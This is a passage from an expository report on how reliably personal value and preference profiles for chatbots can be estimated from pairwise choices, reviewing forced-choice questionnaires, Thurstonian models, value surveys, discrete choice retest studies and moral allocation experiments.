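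Hierarchical estimation doesn't measure individual differences any more reliably, either. If everyone answers the same number of questions, it multiplies all departures from the average by the same factor, so the correlation across people between two days' estimates doesn't change. But profiles can look much more stable than they are, because both days' estimates move towards the same average. In the population described earlier, the eight averages also have a standard deviation of 0.5. Two hierarchical profiles of the same person, each from 30 separate comparisons, would correlate at about 0.84 across the eight weights, but their departures from the average would correlate at only 0.53. Two different people's profiles would correlate at about 0.65, although their true weights correlate at 0.50. To find out whether such profiles capture anything individual, a developer would have to subtract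 the population average before comparing them.

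## Forced-choice questionnaires of values and personality

Ana compared random pairs of answers. Psychologists who write questionnaires choose the options carefully, and for decades they have scored individuals from a few dozen forced choices. Their questionnaires indicate how much good design can improve on the numbers calculated for Ana.

A forced-choice questionnaire presents short statements in blocks, and the respondent ranks the statements in each block or marks the ones that fit best and worst. *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011) gives an example block of four statements, about relaxing easily, attention to detail, enjoying work with others and high personal standards. A respondent who would agree with all four on a rating scale has to choose between them in this format.

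### From blocks of statements to trait scores

A ranking of n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons: one for a pair, three for a triplet and six for a block of four. If a respondent ranks four statements in the order A, D, B, C, then A beats the other three, D beats B and C, and B beats C. If the respondent marks only the best (A) and the worst (C), the comparison between B and D is missing. In a triplet, marking the best and the worst gives the full ranking, so two clicks yield three comparisons. These give less information than three separate comparisons, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

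The Thurstonian item response model applies Thurstone's choice model to these comparisons. The value of statement i to a person is

t_i = μ_i + λ_i η_a + ε_i

where η_a is the person's score on the trait that the statement measures, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across people. The loading λ_i says how strongly the trait affects the statement's appeal, μ_i is its average appeal, and ε_i is everything else, with variance ψ_i². If statement k measures trait b, then

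P(i over k) = Φ((μ_i − μ_k + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²))

A person who is one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness and average in sociability is choosing between two equally popular statements, one about tidiness and one about company. If both loadings are 0.8 and each statement's value has a total variance of 1, the person picks the tidiness statement 83% of the time. With loadings of 0.6, this falls to 70%.

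The trait scores here correspond to the unknown weights in Ana's profile, and the loadings to the known features, but each comparison involves only two traits. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares first estimate the properties of the statements from everyone's answers. They then find each person's most probable trait scores, given that person's answers and the distribution of traits in the population. Like hierarchical estimation, this pulls the scores towards the average.

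### Reliability in simulations and in a real sample

To test the model, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares simulated 1,000 people answering 60 statements about five traits, 12 per trait. In one version, every statement described a high level of its trait. In the other, half the comparisons paired a statement describing a high level with one describing a low level, such as struggling to organise paperwork. Psychologists call the direction of a statement its keying. The table gives the range of reliabilities across the five traits.

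| Format | Comparisons | All statements keyed the same way | Mixed keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pairs | 30 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.77–0.81 |
| 20 triplets | 60 | 0.71–0.77 | 0.85–0.87 |
| 15 blocks of four | 90 | 0.71–0.77 | 0.88–0.90 |

Thirty comparisons with mixed keying did considerably better than Ana's 30, which gave 0.58. But the simulated statements had loadings between 0.65 and 0.95, and real statements rarely load that highly.

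Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also built a real test of the Big Five personality traits with 20 mixed triplets, and 438 British volunteers took it online. The reliabilities were 0.77 for extraversion, 0.73 for openness, 0.70 for neuroticism, 0.69 for conscientiousness and 0.60 for agreeableness. Most loadings were between 0.5 and 0.7. The reliabilities were higher, 0.78 to 0.84, when the same people rated the same 60 statements on a five-point scale, because a rating carries more information than a choice.

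The average of 0.70 is slightly below the 0.73 calculated for Ana at 60 comparisons. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.90 would take about 77 triplets, or 230 comparisons, close to the 200 calculated for Ana. These figures may be optimistic because they come from the model's standard errors for a single sitting, which count any passing mood as part of the trait. The volunteers had also rated each triplet just before ranking it, which probably made their choices more consistent.

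### Why a profile may not allow comparisons between people

The older way to score forced choices is to count points. Suppose each of ten blocks contains one statement about security, one about kindness and one about achievement. A statement earns two points for first place, one for second and none for third, so everyone's points add up to 30. Suppose also that three people hold these values with different strengths, on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer without error.

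| Person | True strength (security, kindness, achievement) | Score (security, kindness, achievement) |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 9, 8, 7 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Eli | 5, 3, 1 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Fay | 3, 5, 1 | 10, 20, 0 |

Dana and Eli have identical scores, although Dana's weakest value is stronger than Eli's strongest. Fay scores twice as high as Dana on kindness but cares about it less. The scores correctly show which value each person ranks higher, but not whether that person holds it more strongly than someone else does.

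Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative. The fixed total distorts the relations between values, because a higher score on one value must be offset by lower scores on others. If K such scores have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/(K − 1), even if the values themselves are unrelated. With three values, the average correlation is −0.5.

Ipsative scores are adequate for an assistant that serves only Dana, since its choice between a kinder answer and a safer one depends on Dana's own priorities. They are a bigger problem for pluralistic alignment. The jurors' profiles in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* are ipsative because their weights sum to one, so a juror who cares intensely about everything can have the same profile as one who barely cares about anything.

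### When the Thurstonian model solves the problem

A choice between two statements keyed the same way depends on the difference between two trait scores, so someone high on both traits and someone low on both will answer alike. If only one statement describes a low level of its trait, the choice depends on the sum of the scores, and these two people will answer differently. A questionnaire with both kinds of comparison can therefore measure each trait separately, and its scores are not ipsative.

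Without mixed keying, more questions help only up to a point. If all loadings are equal, the answers contain no information about a person's average across the traits, and the reliability can't exceed

(K − 1)(1 − r)/K

where K is the number of traits and r is the correlation between them. The limit is 0.50 for two unrelated traits, 0.80 for five and 0.97 for thirty. With many unrelated traits almost everyone's average is close to zero, so not knowing it does little harm. Unequal loadings relax the limit somewhat, but it explains why the reliabilities in the middle column of the earlier table stopped rising between 60 and 90 comparisons.

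*On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models* (Bürkner, Schulte and Holling, 2019) argues that mixed keying undermines a forced choice's resistance to faking in settings such as hiring. A forced choice resists faking only if the statements in a block are equally attractive. When one statement describes an obvious fault, nearly every applicant will avoid it, and the block reveals little about anyone. In the paper's simulations, which covered three to five traits, reliabilities were 0.88 to 0.96 with mixed triplets but only 0.39 to 0.85 when all statements had the same keying. With the same keying, the estimated correlations between traits were also far too negative, a sign that the scores were still partly ipsative.

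With thirty traits and 90 same-keyed triplets, Bürkner and colleagues obtained a reliability of 0.87 when the traits were unrelated. When every pair of traits correlated at 0.3, reliability fell to 0.70, close to the formula's limit of 0.68. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) concluded in a follow-up, *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, that same-keyed scores remain partly ipsative even with thirty traits, and that reliabilities are too low in most realistic conditions.

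Faking is less of a concern with chatbots, because a user who wants useful answers has little reason to pretend. Random pairs of chatbot answers also resemble mixed keying, since one answer may be both briefer and warmer than the other, or briefer but colder. A system that offered only trade-offs between attractive qualities would lose this advantage. Bürkner and colleagues also found that standard errors were larger for people with extreme scores than for people with average ones, and that the largest were about four times the smallest. A chatbot's profiles would therefore be least precise for the users who differ most from everyone else.

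### Schwartz's values and best-worst scaling

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. His original survey asks people to rate how important 57 items are as guiding principles in their lives. Most people rate nearly everything as important, so Schwartz recommended subtracting each person's average from their ratings, which makes the ratings ipsative too.

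Lee, Soutar and Louviere's *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values* replaced the ratings with best-worst scaling. Respondents see 11 sets of values and mark the most and least important value in each. A value's score is the number of times they mark it most important minus the number of times they mark it least important, with the difference divided by the number of times it appears. The study gave this version to 404 people in Western Australia and the rating survey to 202 others. The best-worst version took 12 minutes less on average and reproduced Schwartz's circle more closely than the raw ratings did.

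Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) used the same design in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. Each set contains five or six values, each value appears six times, and each pair appears together three times. Marking one value "most" and another "least" determines seven of the ten comparisons in a set of five and nine of the 15 in a set of six, so the 11 sets yield 87 comparisons from 22 marks. Each "most" adds a point and each "least" subtracts one, so the scores always sum to zero and are ipsative.

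Liang and colleagues gave this best-worst questionnaire twice to 100 people within minutes, and had 101 others rank the ten values twice. The best-worst results were more reliable than the rankings. The order of the middle values is still unclear, because people on average never marked about 2.3 of the ten values as most or least important, and these all scored zero.

### How well value scores hold up over time

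A retest within minutes leaves little time for moods to change. Longer intervals give much lower correlations. In *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale*, 184 people retook a new questionnaire after five weeks, and their scores on its four scales correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 with their earlier scores. The same paper cites average retest correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 from two studies of Schwartz's values.

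Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019), in *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach*, introduced a longer best-worst survey with narrower values. It has 21 sets of five items, or 147 comparisons by the count above. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, gave this survey to 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The correlations between the two sets of scores for 20 values ranged from 0.42 for preserving one's public image to 0.75 for concern for animals, and averaged 0.55. For 15 personality traits, which 2,424 of these people rated on a conventional scale, the correlations averaged 0.75. Values may still be as stable as traits, because each value score came from a single item shown five times, whereas each trait score combined four different items.

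People who held a value strongly seemed more stable on it. For wealth, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. If this is right, a user's strongest values are the most dependable part of the profile. But the scoring may account for some of the pattern. Lake and colleagues used the square root of the ratio of "most" to "least" marks, which spreads out high scores and compresses low ones. That alone can make this kind of correlation rise towards the top of the scale. They consider measurement error an unlikely explanation, and found a similar pattern when they compared best-worst scores with ratings.

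Slow changes of mind explain only part of these low correlations. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year panel study, reports average correlations of 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, about 0.53 over each of two three-year intervals, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. If real change were the main reason for the low one-year figure, the correlation should have dropped much further over longer intervals. Measurement error affects the one-year and 12-year figures equally, so dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly removes it, which suggests that lasting values correlated at about 0.83 over the additional 11 years. Most of the gap between the 12-year correlation and 1 was therefore already present after one year, and probably came from error and session variance.

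Results for broader groups of values are mixed. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, four broad groups correlated at 0.71 to 0.78 between two waves. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports correlations of 0.43 to 0.72 for three such groups between successive waves of German panel data, with 878 to 3,289 people per comparison. None of these correlations reaches the 0.9 customarily required for judging individuals.

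### What ad hoc comparisons lack

These instruments have advantages that a chatbot's occasional "which answer do you prefer?" lacks. Their developers discard most of the statements they try. Tsaousis and Al-Owidha (2024), in *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)*, wrote 200 items, tested them on 1,484 students and kept 75 items, which they arranged in 25 triplets of similar social desirability. For the ten-value survey, Lee and colleagues chose items that had measured the intended value in at least 81% of 185 earlier studies. This selection matters because, when a person is equally likely to choose either statement, a comparison between statements with loadings of 0.8 carries about three times as much information as one between statements with loadings of 0.6. Nobody selects pairs of chatbot answers this way, and many pairs differ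 mainly in ways unrelated to the user's values.

Because hundreds of people answer the same blocks, the analyst also knows how popular each statement is before scoring anyone. If 80% of people prefer statement A to statement B, choosing A is weak evidence about a person, and the model accounts for this. When each pair of chatbot answers appears only once, the analyst can't estimate how popular each answer is in general. Suppose a user picks an answer because it is correct and the other is wrong. If correctness is not among the features and the correct answer is also longer, the model will partly attribute the choice to a preference for longer answers. The features are usually estimates too, often made by another AI model, and their errors add to the errors in the weights.

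The questionnaires also measure a fixed number of traits and cover them evenly. The Big Five test uses 60 comparisons to determine five scores, and each trait appears in 24 of those comparisons. Chatbot answers vary in many more ways, and how often each difference appears depends on what the user asks. If only three of a user's 30 pairs differ noticeably in humour, the weight on humour depends almost entirely on those three choices.

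## Stated-preference surveys given twice to the same people

A chatbot user compares two particular answers. Economists' discrete choice experiments are closer to this task than value questionnaires, which ask about broad principles. In these experiments, each respondent chooses several times between options, such as two water policies or two bags of apples, that differ in price and a few other attributes. Many of these surveys also offer the option of leaving things as they are. The economist then fits weights to the choices with a random utility model. Some researchers have given the same people exactly the same choices again weeks, months or years later, which measures retest agreement directly.

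### A Swiss survey repeated after six months and two years

In May 2012, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in German-speaking Switzerland about traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals in rivers and lakes. Each person made six choices between two policies for upgrading treatment plants and a third option of no change. The policies differed in the remaining risk to wildlife, in whether they covered the whole country or only the respondent's canton, and in how soon scientists would know the effects on human health. They also added between 10 and 150 francs a year to the household's water bill. Six months later 304 of these people made the same six choices in the same order, and 245 did so after two years.

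The agreement rates come from the 131 people who took all three surveys. They repeated 62.5% of their choices after six months and 58.9% after two years. Agreement between the two later surveys, which were 18 months apart, was 60.9%. Each figure is based on fewer than 800 choices, so the differences between them could be due to chance. After six months, one person in five repeated all six choices, and 6% repeated none.

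Many answers changed within a single survey. In the first survey, 250 respondents saw their first question again a few minutes later, without warning, and 79.6% gave the same answer. After six months, 66.4% of the 131 gave the same answer to that question.

The gap between these two figures gives a rough idea of how far preferences moved. If a person's chance of choosing an option is p₁ in one sitting and p₂ in another, agreement between the sittings is lower than agreement within a sitting by

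(p₁ − p₂)²

on average. A fall of 13 percentage points therefore means that a person's chance of choosing a given option typically changed by about 36 points. For comparison, the session variance assumed for Ana, a fifth of the variance between people, would lower her agreement by only about 3 points. This shows how blunt a measure retest agreement is, since the same session variance keeps the reliability of a one-sitting profile below 0.83.

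The Swiss figures suggest that people's weights varied more than Ana's, but they probably exaggerate the difference. Some respondents will have remembered an answer they gave a few minutes before, the two figures come from different groups, and six months is long enough for people to really change their minds. Still, for Ana's assumption to look adequate, memory and real change would have to explain about three quarters of the fall.

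After each choice, respondents rated their certainty from 0 to 10. At all three intervals, they were roughly three percentage points more likely to repeat a choice for each additional point of certainty. Asking users how sure they are may therefore be an easy way to find the answers most likely to change. Age, sex, income and education made no detectable difference.

People were also more likely to repeat a choice after six months if the options differed a lot. The effect was weaker over 18 months and absent over two years. Brouwer and colleagues attribute this to learning, but the two later surveys did not agree with each other noticeably better than with the first, as they should have if respondents had learned what they wanted.

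### Willingness to pay in the same survey

Economists usually convert weights into willingness to pay, which is the weight on an improvement divided by the weight on price. For the 131 people, average willingness to pay for low environmental risk in the whole country was 103 francs a year at first, 77 after six months and 87 after two years. Brouwer and colleagues also asked people directly for the most they would pay. Among the 69 who answered this open-ended question after making their choices on all three occasions, the average fell from 103 francs to 96 and then 84.

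Over two years, the choice-based average fell by 15% and the open-ended one by 18%, which weakens the paper's conclusion that open-ended answers are stable and choice-based estimates are not. The paper bases this conclusion on the fact that only the changes in the choice-based estimates were statistically significant, but the confidence intervals for the choice-based averages overlap widely. Whether the choice-based average rose or fell also depended on whom the analyst counted. It rose from 106 to 141 francs among all 304 people who returned after six months, but it fell among the 131 of them who later returned again.

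Question order affected answers far more than the passage of two years did. In the third survey, half the respondents got the open-ended question before the choices, and they offered 157 francs on average, compared with 95 for those who got it afterwards. The amounts people named after the choices also tended to follow the price of the option they had just picked. Everyone saw the same final question each time, so this influence was constant and may have made the open-ended answers look more stable than the underlying preferences were.

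### Other surveys, and agreement by chance

Agreement was similar in two other environmental surveys. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation* (Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje, 2012), 172 people in central Germany chose between three plans for wind farms, and 59% of their choices were the same eleven months later. In *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas* (Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues, 2014), the figure was 57% after a year.

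Agreement tends to be higher in surveys about private goods and health, which researchers have mostly repeated sooner. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen had 25 people in Copenhagen choose between bags of apples twice, two weeks apart. At the end of each session, a volunteer drew one of the twelve questions from a hat, and everyone bought the bag they had chosen in it. Participants repeated 78.7% of their choices. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, Gamper, Holzner and colleagues had about 300 people in Germany and 305 in France choose between health states described by eleven attributes. After four to six weeks, agreement was 80.2% in Germany and 70.6% in France.

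In the hardest task, Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh asked people in New Zealand to rank six ways of managing a beach (*Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*). When the same people ranked them again three months later, only 29% of the options kept their rank.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because people agree with themselves by chance more often when there are fewer options. In the wind survey, respondents chose the three plans 37%, 35% and 27% of the time at first, and 35%, 37% and 28% the second time. If their answers on the two occasions were unrelated, they would still match in 0.37 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.37 + 0.27 × 0.28 = 34% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

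kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The chance rates below for the Swiss survey assume that people who wanted one of the two policies on offer were evenly divided between them. The chance rates for the health survey are calculated from its published kappas.

| Survey | Interval | Tasks per person | Options per task | Retest agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
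|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment (Brouwer and colleagues) | 6 months | 6 | 3 | 62.5% | 40% | 0.38 |
| Water treatment (Brouwer and colleagues) | 24 months | 6 | 3 | 58.9% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Wind farms (Liebe and colleagues) | 11 months | 5 | 3 | 59% | 34% | 0.38 |
| Apples (Mørkbak and Olsen) | 2 weeks | 12 | 3 | 78.7% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Health, Germany (Gamper and colleagues) | 4–6 weeks | 16 | 2 | 80.2% | 50% | 0.61 |
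| Health, France (Gamper and colleagues) | 4–6 weeks | 16 | 2 | 70.6% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Beaches (Matthews and colleagues) | 3 months | 1 | 6, ranked | 29% | 17% | 0.15 |

The environmental surveys have lower kappas, but we can't tell whether this is because of the longer intervals or because few people have thought about paying for cleaner wastewater. We also can't attribute the apple buyers' consistency to the real payments, since Mørkbak and Olsen had no unpaid group and respondents to the German health survey were equally consistent without real consequences. The gap between Germany and France shows that the same questionnaire can be considerably more reliable in one population than in another. The formula in the first section gives an average modal share between 0.80 and 0.89 in Germany and between 0.71 and 0.82 in France, so even a perfect profile would predict single answers less well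 in France.

Liebe and colleagues also summarise three health surveys with two options per question, in which people repeated 76% to 87% of their choices over intervals of up to four months. In one of these, by Bryan and colleagues in 2000, British students repeated 86% of their choices within minutes and 86% after two weeks, which suggests little session variance. The large fall in Switzerland may therefore be due more to the long interval or the unfamiliar subject than to ordinary day-to-day variation.

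However, a high kappa does not show that answers reflect anything particular to the person. Chance rates like the one worked out above depend on how popular each option is over the whole survey, and don't account for how much people agree on each question. Suppose 90% of people prefer the left-hand option in one question and 90% prefer the right-hand option in another. Each side is chosen half the time overall, so the chance rate is 50%, yet two strangers would give the same answer 82% of the time. People with no distinctive preferences could therefore score a high kappa. For a value profile, a better benchmark is how often two different people agree on the same question.

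### Which answers people repeat

The wind survey suggests that people are more consistent about whether they would pay to restrict wind farms than about which restrictions they want. One of the three plans cost nothing extra, while the other two restricted wind farms and raised electricity bills. If we count the two restrictive plans as one answer, agreement rises from 59% to 75%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.46. Liebe and colleagues argue that counting only identical choices is too strict a test for people who switch between the restrictive plans, because they may value both about equally.

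Mørkbak and Olsen fitted one set of weights to all 25 apple buyers and used it to calculate how much better each chosen bag was than the next best. The larger the difference, the more likely the person was to choose the same bag two weeks later, as a random utility model predicts. But because the weights were shared, a large difference also meant that the person had chosen what most people liked, so part of the result may be that conventional choices are easier to repeat than unusual ones. People who took longer over the second survey repeated fewer choices. This fits the idea that people choose more slowly when the options are close in value, but the result was only weakly significant.

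Respondents were poor judges of their own consistency. In the apple study, 68% did not know whether they had changed any answers, and the two people who thought they had changed some repeated 83% of their choices, more than the group average. Self-rated certainty also did not predict agreement between the two surveys, unlike in Switzerland, but the study had 25 participants, who rated their certainty only once per survey, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

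Matthews and colleagues used their three waves to test whether people's preferences become more stable with practice. According to the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first and more consistently as they learn what they want. If they instead construct their preferences on the spot, repeating the questions months later should not make their answers much more consistent. Willingness to pay was no more stable between the second and third waves than between the first and second. This fits constructed preferences, but Plott's hypothesis also requires people to experience the consequences of their choices, and nobody in the survey saw a beach change. Chatbot users do read the longer or franker answers they asked for, so their preferences might become more stable with use.

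### Steady averages, changeable people

Most of these studies conclude that preferences are fairly stable, meaning that the population averages stayed about the same, even when people changed 40% of their answers. In the wind survey, respondents changed 355 of their 860 choices. They switched away from the plan with no extra cost 118 times and to it 96 times, so its share fell only from 37% to 35%. Switches between the other two plans cancelled out to the same extent.

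The same thing happens to weights. Suppose 300 people from Ana's population each answer 30 comparisons on two days, and their true weights don't change. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.43, so the difference between one person's two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.43 × √2 = 0.61. That is larger than the standard deviation of people's true weights, which is 0.5. The difference between the two group averages has a standard deviation of only 0.61/√300 = 0.035. An economist would correctly report that the average weight on brevity was stable, but a developer who relied on the individual profiles would find many had changed considerably.

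Even a test that compares the whole distribution of weights can't detect individual changes that leave the distribution the same. The models in Brouwer and colleagues estimate the average of each weight and its spread across people. If every respondent had exchanged weights with someone else between the two surveys, both numbers would have stayed the same. The finding that the weights did not differ significantly after two years is therefore compatible with any amount of change in individuals. The finding also depends on sample size, because a small survey may miss a real change in the averages.

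Averages do reveal changes that people share. In *Stability of Stated Preferences*, Luyten and Kessels (2023) asked people in Flanders to make ten choices, each between two vaccination programmes, in December 2019, and asked them the same questions in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Among the 612 people with usable answers from both dates, the average weight on preventing deaths fell by about 30%. Luyten and Kessels suggest that daily news of deaths may have made people less sensitive to them. In the full samples, people in the second survey also cared more about eradicating a disease and about certainty that the vaccine works, but these increases did not appear among the 612, so they may reflect a change in who took part rather than in anyone's values.

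The average weight on deaths fell by 0.28, from 0.92 to 0.64, which was still small compared with the differences between people (the standard deviation across individuals was about 1.0 on both occasions). Luyten and Kessels compare only averages, so we can't tell whether everybody cared slightly less about deaths or a minority changed completely.

The most relevant evidence for value profiles would be the correlation between individual weights estimated from two separate surveys, but few studies calculate it. *Preference and WTP stability for public forest management* (Czajkowski, Barczak and colleagues, 2016) comes closest. Its respondents made 24 choices about forests and were surveyed again six months later. Average willingness to pay was fairly stable, both within the survey and over the six months. The differences came mainly from changes in how much people differed from one another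 and from imperfect correlations between the same person's estimates.

Researchers who ask people directly for an amount of money have reported such correlations more often. Liebe and colleagues cite a review of eight studies of this kind, with reliability coefficients from 0.30 to 0.95 over intervals of two weeks to three years and no clear explanation for the spread. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* criticises much of the research on these questions for misunderstanding reliability, which depends on whether people keep their positions relative to one another. A survey is therefore perfectly reliable if everyone offers 20 francs less the second time. An unchanged average doesn't show that a survey can compare individuals, because they may have changed places. A profile that guides an assistant must also get the person's own trade-offs right.

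### Who returns for the second survey

All of these figures come from people who agreed to take the survey again. In Switzerland, 30% returned after six months and 25% after two years, and only 13% took part all three times. If more consistent people are more likely to return, retests overstate how consistent the population is.

*Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2015) reports on a survey about food technologies, including one that uses stem cells, which was repeated after six months. People who chose to take the retest had already been more consistent in the first survey. According to the paper, earlier studies that found high agreement without accounting for this overstate the consistency of the general population. Consistency also depended on the complexity of the choice and on a measure of the respondent's cognitive capability.

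An invented example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose half the population would repeat 70% of their choices and the other half 50%, so the true average is 60%. If 40% of the more consistent group return but only 20% of the other group do, average agreement in the retest will be about 63%. The error would be larger if consistency and returning were more strongly linked, and researchers can't correct it by recruiting more people in the same way.

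Matthews and colleagues found no sign of this selection. People who had ranked the beaches more consistently in the second wave were no more likely to return for the third. However, everyone in that comparison had already returned once, so the least consistent respondents may have dropped out before anyone could measure their consistency.

Researchers also remove some respondents after collecting the data. In Luyten and Kessels, 838 respondents completed both surveys, but only 612 passed the quality checks, which excluded people who rushed, gave the same answer to all ten questions or rejected an option that was better in every way. These checks make sense in a study of vaccine priorities, but a personalised assistant also has to serve careless and hurried users, whose profiles would be less reliable than the published figures imply.

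### Repeated choices between gambles

Experiments with gambles show how consistent people are when two options are almost equally attractive to them. In Aydogan and Gao's *Experience and rationality under risk* (2020), 89 students in Rotterdam chose between pairs of gambles. One gamble might offer a 33% chance of €24 and otherwise €17, and the other the same chance of a larger prize and otherwise €9. A computer adjusted the larger prize after each choice, over seven steps, to find the amount that made the two gambles about equally attractive to the student. The median amount for the first pair was €58.

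At the end of this part of the experiment, each student repeated one of the final steps. They made the same choice in 70.8% of cases, and the reversals showed no clear tendency in either direction. Aydogan and Gao consider this rate satisfactory because the students were nearly indifferent between the options by then, and note that reversal rates of up to a third are common in such research.

If the students had been exactly indifferent, a random utility model would predict 50% agreement. Agreement may have been higher because seven steps did not bring everyone to indifference, or because some students remembered their earlier choice, since the whole session took about 45 minutes. With 89 repeated choices, the 95% interval for agreement is about 61% to 80%.

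The chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices after three days, about the same rate as people choosing between nearly equivalent gambles. We would also expect users to reverse a third of their choices if the two answers they were choosing between were about equally good, so this rate doesn't prove that they lack preferences.

How consistently people choose between gambles is a poor guide to how consistently they choose elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compared people's choices between risky options in an experiment with their food purchases in a supermarket. It measured how closely each set of choices fitted a single stable utility function, not whether people gave the same answer twice. People's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated on all four indices used. If retest agreement is also uncorrelated across tasks,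 a developer can't identify users with reliable profiles by testing their consistency on another task.

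## Moral allocation choices repeated over two weeks

Some researchers have already designed systems in which people's profiles vote on their behalf. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes one for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that hand it out. Choosing a recipient for each donation means weighing the organisations' needs against the length of the drive. The researchers fitted a model to each of 23 people, who included donors, volunteers, recipients and staff members, and the models voted on where each donation should go.

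### Voting models built from 40 to 50 comparisons

In a one-hour session, each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two randomly generated organisations. Up to eight factors described each organisation, including travel time, number of clients, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted Thurstone's model, in which an organisation's value is a weighted sum of the factors. More flexible models predicted slightly less well, probably because they had more unknowns to estimate from the same few choices.

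Participants could then write a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted models. To decide on a donation, each model ranks all the eligible organisations, and an organisation earns more points the higher it ranks. On average, participants thought that staff should have 46% of the votes. Only three staff members took part, so each of their profiles had about 15% of the total vote. A large error in one of these profiles could change the outcome.

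Fourteen participants tested both their fitted model and their handwritten rule on 50 new comparisons. The fitted models predicted an average of 83% of a person's choices, ranging from 56% to 94%. The handwritten rules averaged 78%, ranging from 68% to 92%. With 50 test questions, a typical person's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Of the 15 people who chose between the two, ten preferred the fitted model and five preferred their own rule.

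One recipient rejected a fitted model that predicted 90% of his answers in favour of a rule that predicted 76%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and concluded while writing the rule that size should not matter. A staff member emphasised travel time when comparing organisations but poverty and income when writing her rule, and eventually chose the fitted model because she found it more realistic. The two methods had produced different priorities for the same person, a difference that would not have shown up in a retest using only one of them.

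The accuracy test used new comparisons, not repeated ones, so we can't tell whether the model that predicted only 56% of choices did so because it described the person poorly or because the person chose inconsistently. Some participants said they had applied their rules inconsistently, particularly in the first few questions, and Lee, Kusbit and colleagues noticed that these participants' models tended to be less accurate.

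### The same kidney patients up to twenty times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this inconsistency directly. Participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their number of children, their past drinking and their criminal record. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after the transplant.

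Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. A participant in Study Two could see the same pair 20 times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and randomly swapped the patients' positions so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer from memory.

The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but analysed only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested (19 and 52 people, respectively). They also discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. The results therefore describe unusually persistent and attentive people.

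Three of the repeated pairs in Study Two were easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain five years and had none. The other three were contested. In the pair with the most evenly divided choices, patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese.

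People gave their own more frequent answer (the modal share) at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the contested ones. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, show the chance that one person answers the same way on two occasions and the chance that two different people agree.

| Pair in Study Two | Choices for the more popular patient | Modal share | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with another person |
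|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98% | 98% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99% | 99% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99% | 99% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 80% | 53% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 81% | 50% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 83% | 60% |

Self-agreement depends on both the average modal share and how much the share varies between people. For the first contested pair, the average is 0.858 and the standard deviation is 0.141. If p is a person's modal share, p(1 − p) averages 0.858 × 0.142 − 0.141² = 0.102, so self-agreement is 1 − 2 × 0.102 = 0.80.

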